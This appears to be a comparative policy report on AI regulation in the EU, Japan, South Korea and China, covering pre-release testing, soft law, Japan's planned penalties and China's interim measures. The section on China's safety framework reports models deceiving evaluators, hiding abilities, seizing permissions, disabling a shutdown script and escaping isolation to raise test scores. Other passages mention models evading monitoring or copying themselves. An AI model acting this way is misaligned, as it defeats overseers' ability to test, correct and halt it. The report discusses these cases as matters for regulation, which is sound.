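| How testers contain harm | Few users, limited time | Isolated network, guarded weights |
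| If the test goes badly | The authority suspends the test | The authority can halt training, use or release |

Requiring companies to complete testing before they release a model would need a statute, because the requirement amounts to a licence. In the EU, that means amending the AI Act. The existing compute threshold could trigger the requirement, and the Commission could designate dangerous models below it.

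The statute would also have to settle what happens when the authority doesn't decide in time. If silence counted as approval after 30 days, as it does for ordinary testing outside sandboxes, the riskiest models would get through whenever officials were overworked. If silence counted as refusal, an understaffed authority could delay a harmless model for months. A compromise would be a fixed deadline that the authority can extend once, with written reasons that a court can review.

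Staffing could be the hardest condition to meet. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when it was about to gain the power to demand access to frontier models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Suppose a team of six spends 20 business days testing each model, the minimum that the code of practice suggests in most cases, and another 20 preparing and writing up the results. In a year of about 220 working days, each team could test five models, and the whole unit about 30. That might be just enough for the leading models if the unit did nothing else, but it must also follow up incidents and check companies' reports, and important updates to a model may need new tests. Outside evaluators could take on some of the work if the authority, not the developer, chose them.

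Officials would also need to test the model on the developer's premises, on an isolated network, because moving the weights of an unreleased model to a government computer would give thieves another target. They would use their own test questions, which the developer should not see in advance because it could train the model to do well on them.

The statute would still need to define failure. For the risk that a model helps with biological weapons, legislators could require the authority to block release until the developer shows that its safeguards withstand a determined attack. For loss of control, a Kalkar clause would also give officials little guidance. There, the law could at first make the test and the report compulsory and let the authority block a release only on stated grounds, such as a model evading monitoring or copying itself without permission.

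Legislators who doubt that the tests are good enough could pass the scheme as an experimental law. Such laws can add duties as well as remove them, and they can also grant powers, as the French camera trial did for the police. A three-year trial of compulsory testing would let the authority compare the test results with what the models later did in use. The law could then lapse unless the legislature received a public evaluation and voted to keep it.

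## Non-binding guidance, and why Japan now plans penalties

Officials need a legislature's permission to relax a statute in a sandbox, but they can publish soft law without it. Soft law means guidelines, principles and codes that are not legally binding but that their authors expect people to follow. It doesn't change anyone's legal duties, so a ministry can issue a guideline as soon as it has written one and replace it the next month. Japan has relied on soft law for AI more than the EU or South Korea has. In November 2026, though, its government outlined a bill that would penalise providers of highly capable AI for defying safety orders.

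### How rules without penalties influence companies

Ministries often start with principles, which are short statements of values such as safety or fairness, and then write guidelines on how companies should apply them. Japan's main text is the AI Guidelines for Business, which the communications and industry ministries published in April 2024 and revised in March 2025. It covers companies that develop AI, provide it to others or use it in their work. A company may follow such guidelines without any threat of penalties because they save it the work of devising its own rules and give it an answer when customers ask about safeguards.

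Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement* describes draft "comply or explain" guidelines from 2026. Companies should avoid pirate sites and publish an overview of the programs that collect their training data. Under certain conditions, they should also tell rights holders whether the data included their works. A company that does not comply faces no penalty, but the government will ask it to explain why. This approach depends on someone being able to judge the explanation. A manga publisher probably can for its own works, but the draft does not compel anyone to reveal trade secrets, so companies have an easy explanation for withholding the details that matter most.

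Administrative guidance is more direct. An official asks a particular company to do something without ordering it to. Japan's Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 forbids officials to treat a company worse for refusing, as they had done before. In the 1970s the city of Musashino, in western Tokyo, refused to supply water to blocks of flats whose builder had ignored its development guidelines. The mayor received a criminal fine, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1989.

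A government can also publish the names of those who refuse to follow its guidance. In April 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, Osaka's governor named six pachinko parlours (gambling halls) that had ignored requests to close. Some then closed, but others drew queues of customers who had learned from the list where they could still play. In February 2021 the Diet let governors order businesses to shorten their hours, with fines for those that refused. Naming can work on an AI developer that sells to banks and hospitals, but it would have little effect on someone who releases a model's weights anonymously.

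Procurement gives soft law more force, because a guideline binds a supplier once a ministry writes it into a contract. In a 2024 summary of its thinking on AI rules, *「AI制度に関する考え方」について*, the Cabinet Office's AI Strategy Team expected careful government purchasing to influence practice in other fields. Developers that sell little to the Japanese state have less reason to follow the guidelines.

Courts may also use non-binding texts to decide whether someone took due care. In 1996 the Supreme Court ruled on the case of a boy who suffered brain damage after a spinal anaesthetic. The manufacturer had instructed doctors in its leaflet to measure blood pressure every two minutes, but the doctor followed the common practice of measuring every five. The court held that judges should presume negligence when a doctor departs from a drug's leaflet without good reason. Courts could treat AI guidelines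 the same way after an accident, though no Japanese court seems to have done so yet, and few AI guidelines are as precise as that leaflet. A government panel began discussing liability for AI in November, according to *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026).

### The AI Promotion Act

The Diet passed Japan's general AI statute on 28 May 2025, less than four months after the government's advisers published an interim report on the subject. The statute, the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technology, took full effect on 1 September 2025.

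The Act created an AI Strategy Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and every cabinet minister belongs to. It also requires an AI Basic Plan that sets out the government's policy. The cabinet adopted the first plan in December 2025. The plan guides ministries but creates no duties for companies.

The state's powers over companies are mainly in Article 16, as the news site 日本時事新聞 explains in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). The state gathers information on how people develop and use AI, and analyses cases in which someone has infringed people's rights or interests by using AI for an improper purpose or in an inappropriate way. Based on its findings, it gives companies guidance, advice and information and takes "other necessary measures". Providing information could include publicly naming the company involved, although the article does not mention this. Article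 7 calls on businesses that use AI to cooperate with government policy.

Neither article carries a penalty. If a company does not answer the government's questions, officials can ask again. However, the Act's supplementary provisions require the government to review how the law is working in light of international and social developments, and to take any necessary measures.

### Why Japan chose promotion

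Japan chose non-binding guidance mainly because its government worried more about people not using AI than about people using it. KeAi's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it* summarises a review by Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo. Yokoyama attributes the urgency to "the economic and social cost of AI going unused". Cabinet Office slides from July 2026 show that the working-age population outside Tokyo shrank by about 15 million, or a fifth, in 30 years. They also cite an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could cut working hours by 17.2% on average, equivalent to about 12 million workers.

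Wang and Yokoyama also explain why officials could expect voluntary rules to work. Japanese agencies have long steered companies through recommendations, companies care about compliance and reputation, and ministries coordinate closely with organised business, so a guideline can constrain a company about as much as a law would.

The government never treated soft law as the only option. In a May 2023 paper on legal issues, the lawyer Jun Okada told its AI Strategy Council that choosing between soft and hard law was unproductive. Okada wrote that rules in fast-changing fields soon become outdated, but that a well-designed statute can make business more predictable. The AI Strategy Team's 2024 summary proposed considering a law to supplement the guidelines for developers of high-impact AI, perhaps with a public-private body to run it. The Act passed a year later without imposing such duties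 on these developers.

Wang and Yokoyama found that Japanese respondents scored among the highest in cross-national tests of knowledge about AI but had the least confidence in their own understanding, and that their reluctance to use AI was mostly a matter of trust. The Cabinet Office also says on its page about the Act that many people are anxious about AI's risks. If distrust is holding people back, enforceable safety rules might promote AI better than another campaign to encourage its use.

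### A plan revised in seven months

The government published a draft revision of the Basic Plan in June 2026, only about six months after the cabinet adopted the original. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that the draft emphasised the growing risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. The government adopted the second plan in July, after public comment. The European Commission left its compute threshold unchanged over the same period.

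The comparison makes the Japanese plan look stronger than it was, because a change to the EU threshold would alter which companies owe safety duties. The revised plan promised closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers, but developers could still refuse.

Promotion seems to have gone fairly well by its own measure. According to the KeAi summary, personal use of generative AI has risen sharply since the Act passed, and the share of companies trying it has come close to international levels. Use also rose quickly in countries without such a law, so the Act may explain only part of the increase. Small and medium-sized companies still lag behind large ones in putting AI to work. *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026), another 日本時事新聞 article, puts adoption at 8.9% in health and care and 12.4% in logistics and transport. Wang observes that promotion makes it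 cheaper to try AI but does not supply the money, engineers or managerial authority needed to rebuild a company's processes.

Making guidelines easy to revise also makes the process less open. Since August 2026 an expert group has been rewriting the section on risks in the AI Guidelines for Business. By its third meeting, in October, it had moved from a list of risks to a draft classification and basic approach. Summaries of the discussions are public, but 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026) reports that the secretariat did not publish its papers for any of the three meetings. Outsiders can therefore learn roughly what the experts said but cannot read the text they were discussing. Because guidelines do not need a vote in the Diet, opponents may have no later chance to force a debate.

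### What Article 16 could not obtain

The government set up a working group in the Cabinet Office (制度の在り方検討ワーキンググループ) to review the AI law. It first met on 28 October 2026, almost 14 months after the Act took full effect. Three of its seven members are professors, including the chair, George Shishido of the University of Tokyo. The others are two lawyers (one of them Okada), the head of an AI company and a representative of Keidanren, the main business federation. None represents consumers or the public.

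The minutes of the first meeting, which do not attribute remarks to individuals, record the view that gathering information voluntarily under Article 16 works in some places and not in others, and that it may be time to require some disclosure by law. Because Article 16 presupposes that someone's rights have already been infringed, a member asked whether the state could demand reports while harm was only a possibility. The minutes also record that laws for particular industries apply close to the point of use and leave the development and testing of models without rules.

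In its outline of 18 November, the group said more bluntly that the government had carried out inquiries under Article 16 and that some companies had not cooperated. It did not say which companies, how many there were or what officials had asked them. The outline comes from a government that wants stronger powers, so it warrants some caution. Still, only a few companies develop the most capable models, and a refusal by just one of them could leave officials without the information they need.

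### The planned duties

On 11 November the secretariat proposed limiting new binding rules to specified risks from AI systems above a certain level of performance. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover other risks from those systems and all risks from other systems, such as an ordinary credit-scoring system used by a bank.

The outline of 18 November defined the specified risks more precisely as misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive materials, and unexpected AI behaviour that causes serious disruption to society. It retained the view that regulating AI development or use as such would be inappropriate. *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), also from 日本時事新聞, lists five subjects the statute would cover: a duty to take safety measures, reporting, recommendations and orders, penalties, and a larger role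 for the AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models.

| | Act of 2025 | Planned amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | Voluntary, under guidelines | Compulsory for covered providers |
| Information | The state asks, and companies may refuse | Companies must report serious harm and answer the state's requests |
| If safeguards seem inadequate | Guidance and advice | A recommendation, then an order |
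| If the company still refuses | No sanction | A penalty |

On 27 November, 30 days after the working group's first meeting, the government's AI strategy panel outlined the bill. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), a Jiji Press report, says that the government wants to finalise the bill and submit it to the Diet early. According to *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), a Kyodo report carried by the Chinese portal Sina, the safeguards would, for example, require a covered AI to refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The provider would also have to prevent the AI from autonomously breaking into other companies' servers.

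Suppose officials learn that a popular chatbot gives useful answers about growing a dangerous bacterium. They would first recommend that the provider fix its safeguards, then order it to act if it ignored the recommendation. The provider would face a penalty only if it disobeyed the order. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) puts the maximum penalty for a company at 100 million yen. If officials allowed two weeks at each stage, the chatbot could keep giving those answers for four weeks before any penalty applied. A provider that had neglected its safeguards for a year but fixed them as soon as it received the recommendation would face no penalty.

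In its outline, the working group chose this "indirect" penalty and rejected direct punishment for acts or omissions in developing or using AI. At the first meeting, some members had suggested considering direct penalties and emergency orders where public safety was at stake. The indirect form has a legal advantage because criminal law requires precise offences, and a statute can hardly describe in advance every safeguard that a future model will need. An order can specify exactly what one company must do, so disobeying it is a clear offence even if the statutory duty is broad.

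A company can also challenge an order in court, whereas judges usually refuse to review guidance. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court found that the city's governor had acted unlawfully in using the pandemic law to order a restaurant chain to close early, because Tokyo had not adequately explained why the order was necessary. Officials supervising AI would also need evidence and reasons for their orders, which would make the orders more legitimate but require staff who understand the models.

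Recommendations and orders seem too slow for an AI agent that is already attacking other companies' computers. The five subjects in the November outline don't include an emergency power, so the bill would be stronger if it let the government skip the recommendation when serious harm is imminent.

### Warnings from members and companies

Members of the working group worried that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether the law applied to them. They also warned against using AI law for risks that data protection and industry laws could handle. And if the government could not enforce the rules abroad, the burden would fall mostly on Japanese companies.

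The November outline responds to each concern. It calls for clear criteria and for reporting procedures that do not duplicate those in other laws, and it covers foreign services that people in Japan use to a certain extent. Under the outline, a company that only builds a service on someone else's model should not automatically owe the same duties as the model's provider. The outline also calls for rules that fit those of other countries and protect trade secrets.

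How predictable companies find the rules will depend mostly on the performance threshold, which the outline leaves open. Members had compared the compute thresholds in EU and American state law. One view was that the compute needed for a given ability will fall, so the law should also classify models by measured capabilities. Using compute as the early trigger and capability tests to decide the remaining duties would suit both Japan and the EU, and would probably worry the fewest companies.

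The group also heard from six companies on 11 November. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported binding rules for developers of the most advanced models, with incident reports and a risk report every six months. Google warned against a rigid approach and opposed any duties before release. It wanted incident reporting to cover mainly cases that had caused serious harm in Japan. SB Intuitions, a SoftBank company that develops Japanese language models, asked the government to limit reports to what it needs and to treat foreign and domestic services alike. The Cabinet Office did not publish the papers from OpenAI's Japanese subsidiary or the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI.

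Google's position on timing, that reports should be due only after serious harm in Japan, would leave the biggest gap. Officials would learn little about near misses or dangerous behaviour elsewhere, and for a biological weapon the first report would arrive after the attack. The November outline goes a little further than Google wanted, since it would let the state collect information when serious harm threatens. But it applies to companies that provide AI services and considers how widely people in Japan use them, so a developer that lost control of a model in its laboratory, or let someone steal the weights before release, might never come under the law.

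### South Korea's ethics principles

South Korea also issued non-binding guidance in 2026, though it already had binding rules for the largest models. On 24 August its science ministry announced national AI ethics principles for developers, providers, users, government agencies and civil society. They are based on three values, which are human dignity, the common good and the sustainability of humanity. The seven principles are human-centredness, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency.

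Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, described Korea's AI ethics principles as a declaration of values with "no sanctions for not following them" (Lee, 2026, *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*). He wanted industries and companies to write concrete codes for their own services. In the same article, an unnamed industry official saw little practical effect because developers had to do what the principles ask anyway.

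The principles' vagueness seems a more serious problem than their lack of sanctions. The safety principle calls for risk management suited to a system's purpose, but it does not specify which tests a developer should run or which products a hospital should reject. The ministry plans to add worked cases and checklists for different fields, which may matter more than the principles. The lack of sanctions matters less in South Korea than in Japan because South Korea's AI Basic Act and its decree impose safety duties separately. The principles can also address ordinary users, whom safety statutes for developers do not cover.

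The Korean principles also show that a text that is easy to change may stay the same for years. South Korea's previous national AI ethics standards date from December 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT. The government could revise them without a vote, but took almost six years to do so. Japan revised its Basic Plan sooner because its government had committed to regular reviews.

### Voluntary rules and unwilling companies

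Non-binding guidance suits the many companies that want to use AI properly but do not know how. Threatening a small manufacturer with penalties does not help if nobody on its staff knows what to ask a software supplier. Guidelines can reach thousands of such companies, and ministries can correct them when the advice proves wrong. Other statutes often give organizations a reason to follow guidelines that do not bind them. For example, a hospital that ignores guidance on patient data risks breaking the data protection law.

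No such law backed Article 16 when the government asked frontier developers about their models, so the companies that knew most about the risks could decide how much to tell. A company with something to hide had the strongest reason to refuse. In October 2026, Wang and Yokoyama warned that voluntary compliance gives little protection against rare events with severe consequences. A guideline that 95% of companies follow may work well for hiring software, but for models that could help make a pathogen, the remaining 5% could cause a disaster.

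Wang and Yokoyama also feared that a statute built around promotion might make it harder to regulate later. That has not happened so far, since the government outlined penalties within weeks. The working group still insists, however, that the basic policy of promoting AI need not change. The review clause helped by obliging the government to revisit the law, but it could not supply the missing powers, and the bill to create them had not reached the Diet by early December. If the Diet leaves the performance line to a cabinet order, later governments could move it without another statute. The online medicines judgment suggests that the Diet should then state clearly which risks the line is meant to capture and which duties the order may attach to it.

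## Provisional rules that are revised later, as in China

China's ministries issue binding rules early, each on one narrow subject and often with "interim" in the title, then correct or extend them later. Japan, by contrast, began with voluntary guidance and is only now planning to impose duties. China's experience with this method matters because it has more developers near the frontier of AI than any other country with a codified legal system.

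China used provisional rules before it regulated AI. In 1985 the National People's Congress, China's legislature, authorised the State Council, the central government, to issue provisional rules on economic reform. The legislature was to replace them with statutes once practice had tested them. The interim regulation on value-added tax, for example, took effect in 1994, and a statute replaced it only on 1 January 2026. *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a related habit of trying policies locally before adopting them nationally.

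### From a statute to a filed chatbot

China's AI rules are based on the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 and on the Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. These statutes impose general duties and contain little about AI. Ministries, usually led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, write measures under them on particular technologies. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and rules on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-made or AI-altered media, in January 2023. Duan (2026), in *China AI Note*, lists both among the binding rules in force. National standards add technical detail, and companies file their algorithms and models with the authorities.

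A company that wants to open a chatbot to the public in China tests the model against a national standard that lists 31 risks, most of them kinds of unlawful or offensive content. Under the standard, the company draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company sends its results, along with information about its training data and keyword filters, to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which passes the file to the national office. In practice, the company waits for approval before it launches. It also files its algorithm separately. A firm that only builds an app on a model already on file goes through a lighter registration. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the filing.

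The 90% rule makes sense for offensive jokes, but it is a poor test for rare and severe dangers. If ten of the 1,000 questions concerned making a pathogen, a model could answer all ten and still pass this part of the test.

### The generative AI measures of 2023

The CAC published its draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023, a little over four months after ChatGPT's release. The final text came out on 13 July and took effect on 15 August. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) called the three months between the two versions unusually quick. Six other regulators joined the CAC in issuing the final measures, and Library of Congress' *China* (2023) notes that they kept "interim" in the title. The measures name the three base statutes and the law on scientific and technological progress as their legal basis, according to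 the translation in Digital Policy Alert's *China*.

The regulators softened the text considerably after the comment period.

| Subject | Draft of April 2023 | Final text of July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing and using generative AI products to serve the public | Services offered to the public in China, but not research or internal use |
| Accuracy | Generated content must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to improve accuracy |
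| Training data | Providers guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Unlawful output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct the problem promptly |
| Security assessment | All services for the public | Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Users | Providers verify their real identity and may not profile them | No such rules |
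| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan where no statute sets a penalty | None beyond those in statutes |

Cooley's *China Issues Measures on Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) highlights the profiling and identity rules among the duties dropped from the draft. Several other changes corrected demands that no company could have met, since no language model produces only true statements. Morrison Foerster's *China* (2023) considers the final measures more balanced than the draft, which had proposed extensive restrictions.

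For frontier AI, the change of scope matters most. A company can train a very capable model and use it internally without coming under the measures, so risks that arise before release aren't covered. The regulators probably had in mind universities and firms experimenting with small models, but the exemption applies however capable the model is.

### Rules added since 2023

The ministries seem to have left the 2023 text unchanged since then and added other rules around it. Since 1 September 2025, companies have had to put visible labels on AI-made content and hidden labels in the file's metadata. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified in 2026, driven by labelling and new rules for particular sectors. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports sanctions for labelling violations against Jianying, a video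 editor, and Jimeng AI, an image and video generator.

Interim measures on AI companions went through the same process as the 2023 text. The CAC published a draft in December 2025 and, with four other agencies, issued the final version on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) found that the final version was softer than the draft overall but stricter on protecting children. Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) reports that providers may not make emotional dependence an aim of the service, and must remind users who seem dependent that they are talking to a machine. The measures exclude customer service bots and work assistants unless they offer continuing emotional interaction.

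The legislature moved more slowly. The CAC proposed amendments to the Cybersecurity Law in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the legislature's standing committee adopted a much revised version in October 2025. Since 1 January 2026 the law has contained a clause on AI that promises state support for research and computing infrastructure, as well as better risk monitoring and safety supervision. The clause is mostly an instruction to the state and gives developers no specific duties. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the most serious breaches of network security to 10 million yuan. Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime* describes them as both supporting AI and expanding enforcement.

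Courts have also begun to set rules for AI. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes a Supreme People's Court opinion that makes providers of generative AI services liable only if they were at fault. According to the official commentary, the more autonomous an AI system is, the higher the duty of care of its developers and providers relative to that of its users.

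### The safety framework and loss of control

Binding Chinese rules barely mention loss of control over AI, but a non-binding document covers it in detail. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, lists models that deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or take system permissions without authorisation. It recounts reports of a model that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and of models that broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to improve their test scores. The framework also covers theft of model weights. Its preface warns that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement and that the speed and direction of progress may exceed human control.

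The committee has published a new version of the framework each year since 2024. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), describes this as taking small, quick steps. Wen says the framework is not mandatory, but regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising companies.

Official attention to these risks seems to have grown quickly. An earlier issue of the newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. By September 2026, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) was describing Chinese policymakers as preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic researchers had warned about.

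### An export rule that applied on the day of its draft

On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the commerce ministry's announcement, gave the public until 15 November to comment on the list. From the day of publication until the final list takes effect, it also required companies to register any export of the listed technologies, including transfers already under way. A company must state the recipient, the country, the purpose and the approximate amount of money involved.

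Officials therefore start collecting information before they have settled the rule, and companies know that the rule may still change. A typical EU delegated act takes about ten months to apply. The drawback is that a company has to comply with the list before anyone has heard its objections, though the ministry says it consulted research institutes, trade associations and major firms beforehand. This is easier to defend than an immediate ban because registration is a fairly light duty.

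The draft would prohibit exports of AI techniques for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of AI techniques for finding software flaws. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) quotes the ministry's aim of keeping AI under human control. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the proposal as part of the competition with Washington. Both motives are plausible, and the exemptions suggest that safety was not the only one. Access through an app, a website or a programming interface does not count as an export of the model, so a foreign attacker could still use a restricted model over the internet. Open-source releases would get an automatic licence, although nobody can recall weights once they have been downloaded.

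China's Ministry of Commerce promises to adjust the catalogue of technologies banned or restricted from export as technology changes, and to remove outdated items, according to CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The promise is somewhat credible because the two ministries in charge of the catalogue have revised it several times since 2001.

### Which rules reach frontier risks

| Instrument | Binding? | Main concern | Reach over frontier risks |
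|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Yes | Content and data | Little, and nothing before public release |
| Labelling measures, 2025 | Yes | Marking AI-made content | None |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law, 2026 | Yes | Network security | Theft and cyberattacks, in general terms |
| Companion measures, 2026 | Yes | Emotional dependence, children | None |
| Safety framework 3.0, 2026 | No | AI risks in general | Loss of control, cyberattacks, theft of weights |
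| Export list, 2026 draft | Registration only | Technology leaving China | AI hacking tools sent abroad |

China's binding AI rules mainly concern content, and the text that deals most fully with frontier risks is not binding. This is partly because the CAC is an internet regulator that mainly controls what people see online. But the CAC could use the filing system to test for other risks without changing the 2023 measures. If it added questions on cyberattacks and pathogens to the standard, with a much stricter pass mark, developers would have to meet that mark before a public launch.

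### What a ministry may not do by rule

Under China's Legislation Law, a ministerial rule must implement a statute or a State Council regulation, decision or order. Without such a basis, a ministry may not reduce the rights of citizens and companies, add to their duties or increase its own powers. German and Japanese law set similar limits, but the Chinese statutes that ministries rely on are so broad that a ministry can connect almost any duty on a chatbot to network security or personal data. A duty to test an unreleased model for signs that it might escape control would be harder to derive from these statutes. The new AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law might serve as a basis, though a weak one.

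Another statute, the Administrative Licensing Law, bars ministries from creating licences by rule, which helps explain why the CAC calls its procedure "filing". Formally, the company submits documents for the record, but a company that waits for approval before it launches is in much the same position as a licence applicant.

Where no statute or State Council regulation covers a breach, the penalties a ministry can set are also limited to warnings, public criticism and fines. In 2021 the State Council capped these fines at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan where the breach harms life, health or financial security. A ministry that wants to keep such a fine in the longer term is supposed to seek a statute or State Council regulation. By contrast, the fine for breaching the Personal Information Protection Law can reach 5% of a company's yearly turnover. A frontier safety duty that existed only in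 a ministerial rule would therefore carry only a small fine, though the CAC could still put pressure on a company by delaying its filings.

Judges do little to enforce these limits. A court hearing a suit against an official decision may decline to apply a ministerial rule that conflicts with a statute, but it can't annul the rule. That power belongs to the State Council, to which the ministries answer. A plaintiff can ask for review of lower-ranking documents but not of the rule itself, so the Japanese sellers of online medicines could not have won the same victory in China.

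### The general law that has not arrived

A statute could remove the limits on the duties, licences and fines that ministries can impose. Morrison Foerster reported that the State Council put a draft AI law on its legislative plan in May 2023. More than three years later, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China still had no national AI statute. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng of China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, promised faster work on a basic and comprehensive AI law and on legislation covering data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, but gave no date.

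One scholarly draft, from a group at Nanjing University, is a short law of principles that would leave the specifics to later regulations, according to AI Safety in China. Such a law would suit the provisional method, because ministries could keep writing and revising the details. It would help with frontier AI only if it also authorised duties before release and penalties large enough to matter to a big developer.

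### Speed, learning and discretion

The main argument for provisional rules is speed. China had binding rules on generative AI in force eight and a half months after ChatGPT appeared, and the EU's chapter on general-purpose models began to apply two years after that. The Chinese measures required much less of developers than the EU chapter does, so the dates are not directly comparable. But even a modest rule, once in force, can produce filings, test results and enforcement cases that officials can learn from.

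There is less evidence that officials use what they learn to revise the rules. The largest changes to the generative AI measures came before they took effect, in response to comments rather than experience. Since then, officials have applied what they learned through annual frameworks, new standards and further measures on related subjects. This may be sensible, since standards are easier to change. But the measures have so far been interim more in name than in practice, as the value-added tax rules were.

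The speed of this approach comes with uncertainty for companies. They must judge whether a service can "mobilise" people and keep outputs in line with "core socialist values", a phrase whose meaning depends on the officials who apply it. Broad terms cause trouble in Germany too, but companies there can take a disagreement to a court that may rule against the ministry. In China, the CAC writes the rule, reviews the filings and imposes the sanctions. The forum post *Local detours on a narrow path* argues that regulatory independence isn't really an aspiration in China's political system.

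Defenders seem right that the ministries listened in 2023 and again with the companion rules, and that Chinese developers have stayed near the frontier under this regime. But the concessions went mostly to companies, which have an obvious interest in lighter rules, and nothing obliged the ministries to make them. A government that cared less about its AI industry could use the same powers to issue much harsher interim rules, and companies could not contest them in court.

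### Expiry dates and review clauses elsewhere

Other codified systems make rules provisional by including either an expiry date, as in experimental laws, or a review clause, which keeps the rule in force but requires someone to examine it. China's generative AI measures have neither, so the ministries can leave them unchanged indefinitely.

Expiry dates force a decision on whether to keep a rule, and the decision is often to keep it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany gave its intelligence services new powers for five years. Parliament extended them three times and made them permanent in 2020. South Korea's framework act on regulation applies the idea generally. Unless there is a clear reason for a new rule to continue, it must have an expiry or re-examination date, in principle no more than five years away. For a frontier safety duty, automatic expiry looks dangerous because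 a divided parliament could let the duty lapse without anyone voting against it. That is a bigger worry than an outdated duty staying in force a year too long.

The EU prefers review clauses. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to consider every year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changes. The Commission must also report on the whole act by August 2029 and every four years after that. So far the yearly reviews do not seem to have changed much. For example, the new ban on nonconsensual AI-made sexual images was not in the Commission's original proposal for the Digital Omnibus.

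Older EU laws have a longer record of review. The 1985 directive on defective products required the Commission to report on it every five years. Of the five reports it had written by 2018, only the last led to a replacement, which the EU adopted in 2024. In its first review of the GDPR, in 2020, the Commission found problems with cooperation between national authorities in cross-border cases. It proposed a separate regulation on procedure in 2023, and the EU adopted it in 2025. A five-year gap between finding a fault and fixing it may be tolerable for privacy complaints, but frontier models become obsolete much sooner.

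Japan's review clause worked faster, but the government there already wanted stronger powers. Such clauses seem to speed up changes that officials already favour, but to do little when officials are content with the rule or afraid to reopen it. Legislators could strengthen them by requiring the reviewer to publish, by a fixed date, either a proposed amendment or the reasons for leaving the text alone, along with the incident reports and test results.

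## Rules borrowed from other countries and international bodies

Even with expiry dates and review clauses, each country has to work out its own corrections. A government can avoid some of that work by borrowing rules. Lawyers call a rule or institution borrowed from another legal system a legal transplant.

A state can borrow rules in four main ways. Its legislature can copy the text or categories of a foreign law, as Japan did in the 1890s when it modelled much of its civil code on German drafts. A statute can refer to a standard that another body maintains, such as an international standard for managing AI. The state can join a treaty and adapt its own law to fit. A regulator can accept another country's tests or approvals, as Switzerland does with medical devices certified in the EU.

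### What five countries copied from the AI Act

Mohaned Bahr's essay for the Technical University of Munich describes the EU's AI Act as a central reference point for legislators elsewhere, who adapt parts of it rather than copying it whole. Four Asian laws and a Brazilian bill follow this pattern.

| Country | Status | Taken from the AI Act | Left out | Rules for frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
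| South Korea | In force since January 2026 | Extra duties for sensitive uses, transparency, a compute threshold | List of banned practices | Yes, above 10^26 FLOP |
| Vietnam | In force since March 2026 | Risk levels, conformity checks, transparency | Chapter on general-purpose models | No separate rules |
| Kazakhstan | In force since January 2026 | Risk levels, banned practices | Chapter on general-purpose models | No separate rules |
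| Taiwan | In force since January 2026 | The idea of classifying AI by risk | Direct duties and penalties for companies | None |
| Brazil | Bill, passed by the Senate in December 2024 | Banned and high-risk uses, duties for general-purpose models | The EU's surrounding digital laws | Yes, in the Senate's text |

Vietnam and Kazakhstan copied the EU AI Act's method of sorting AI systems by use, but left out the chapter that EU legislators added because this method had failed to cover ChatGPT. They may have seen little reason to regulate frontier developers, since neither country has any.

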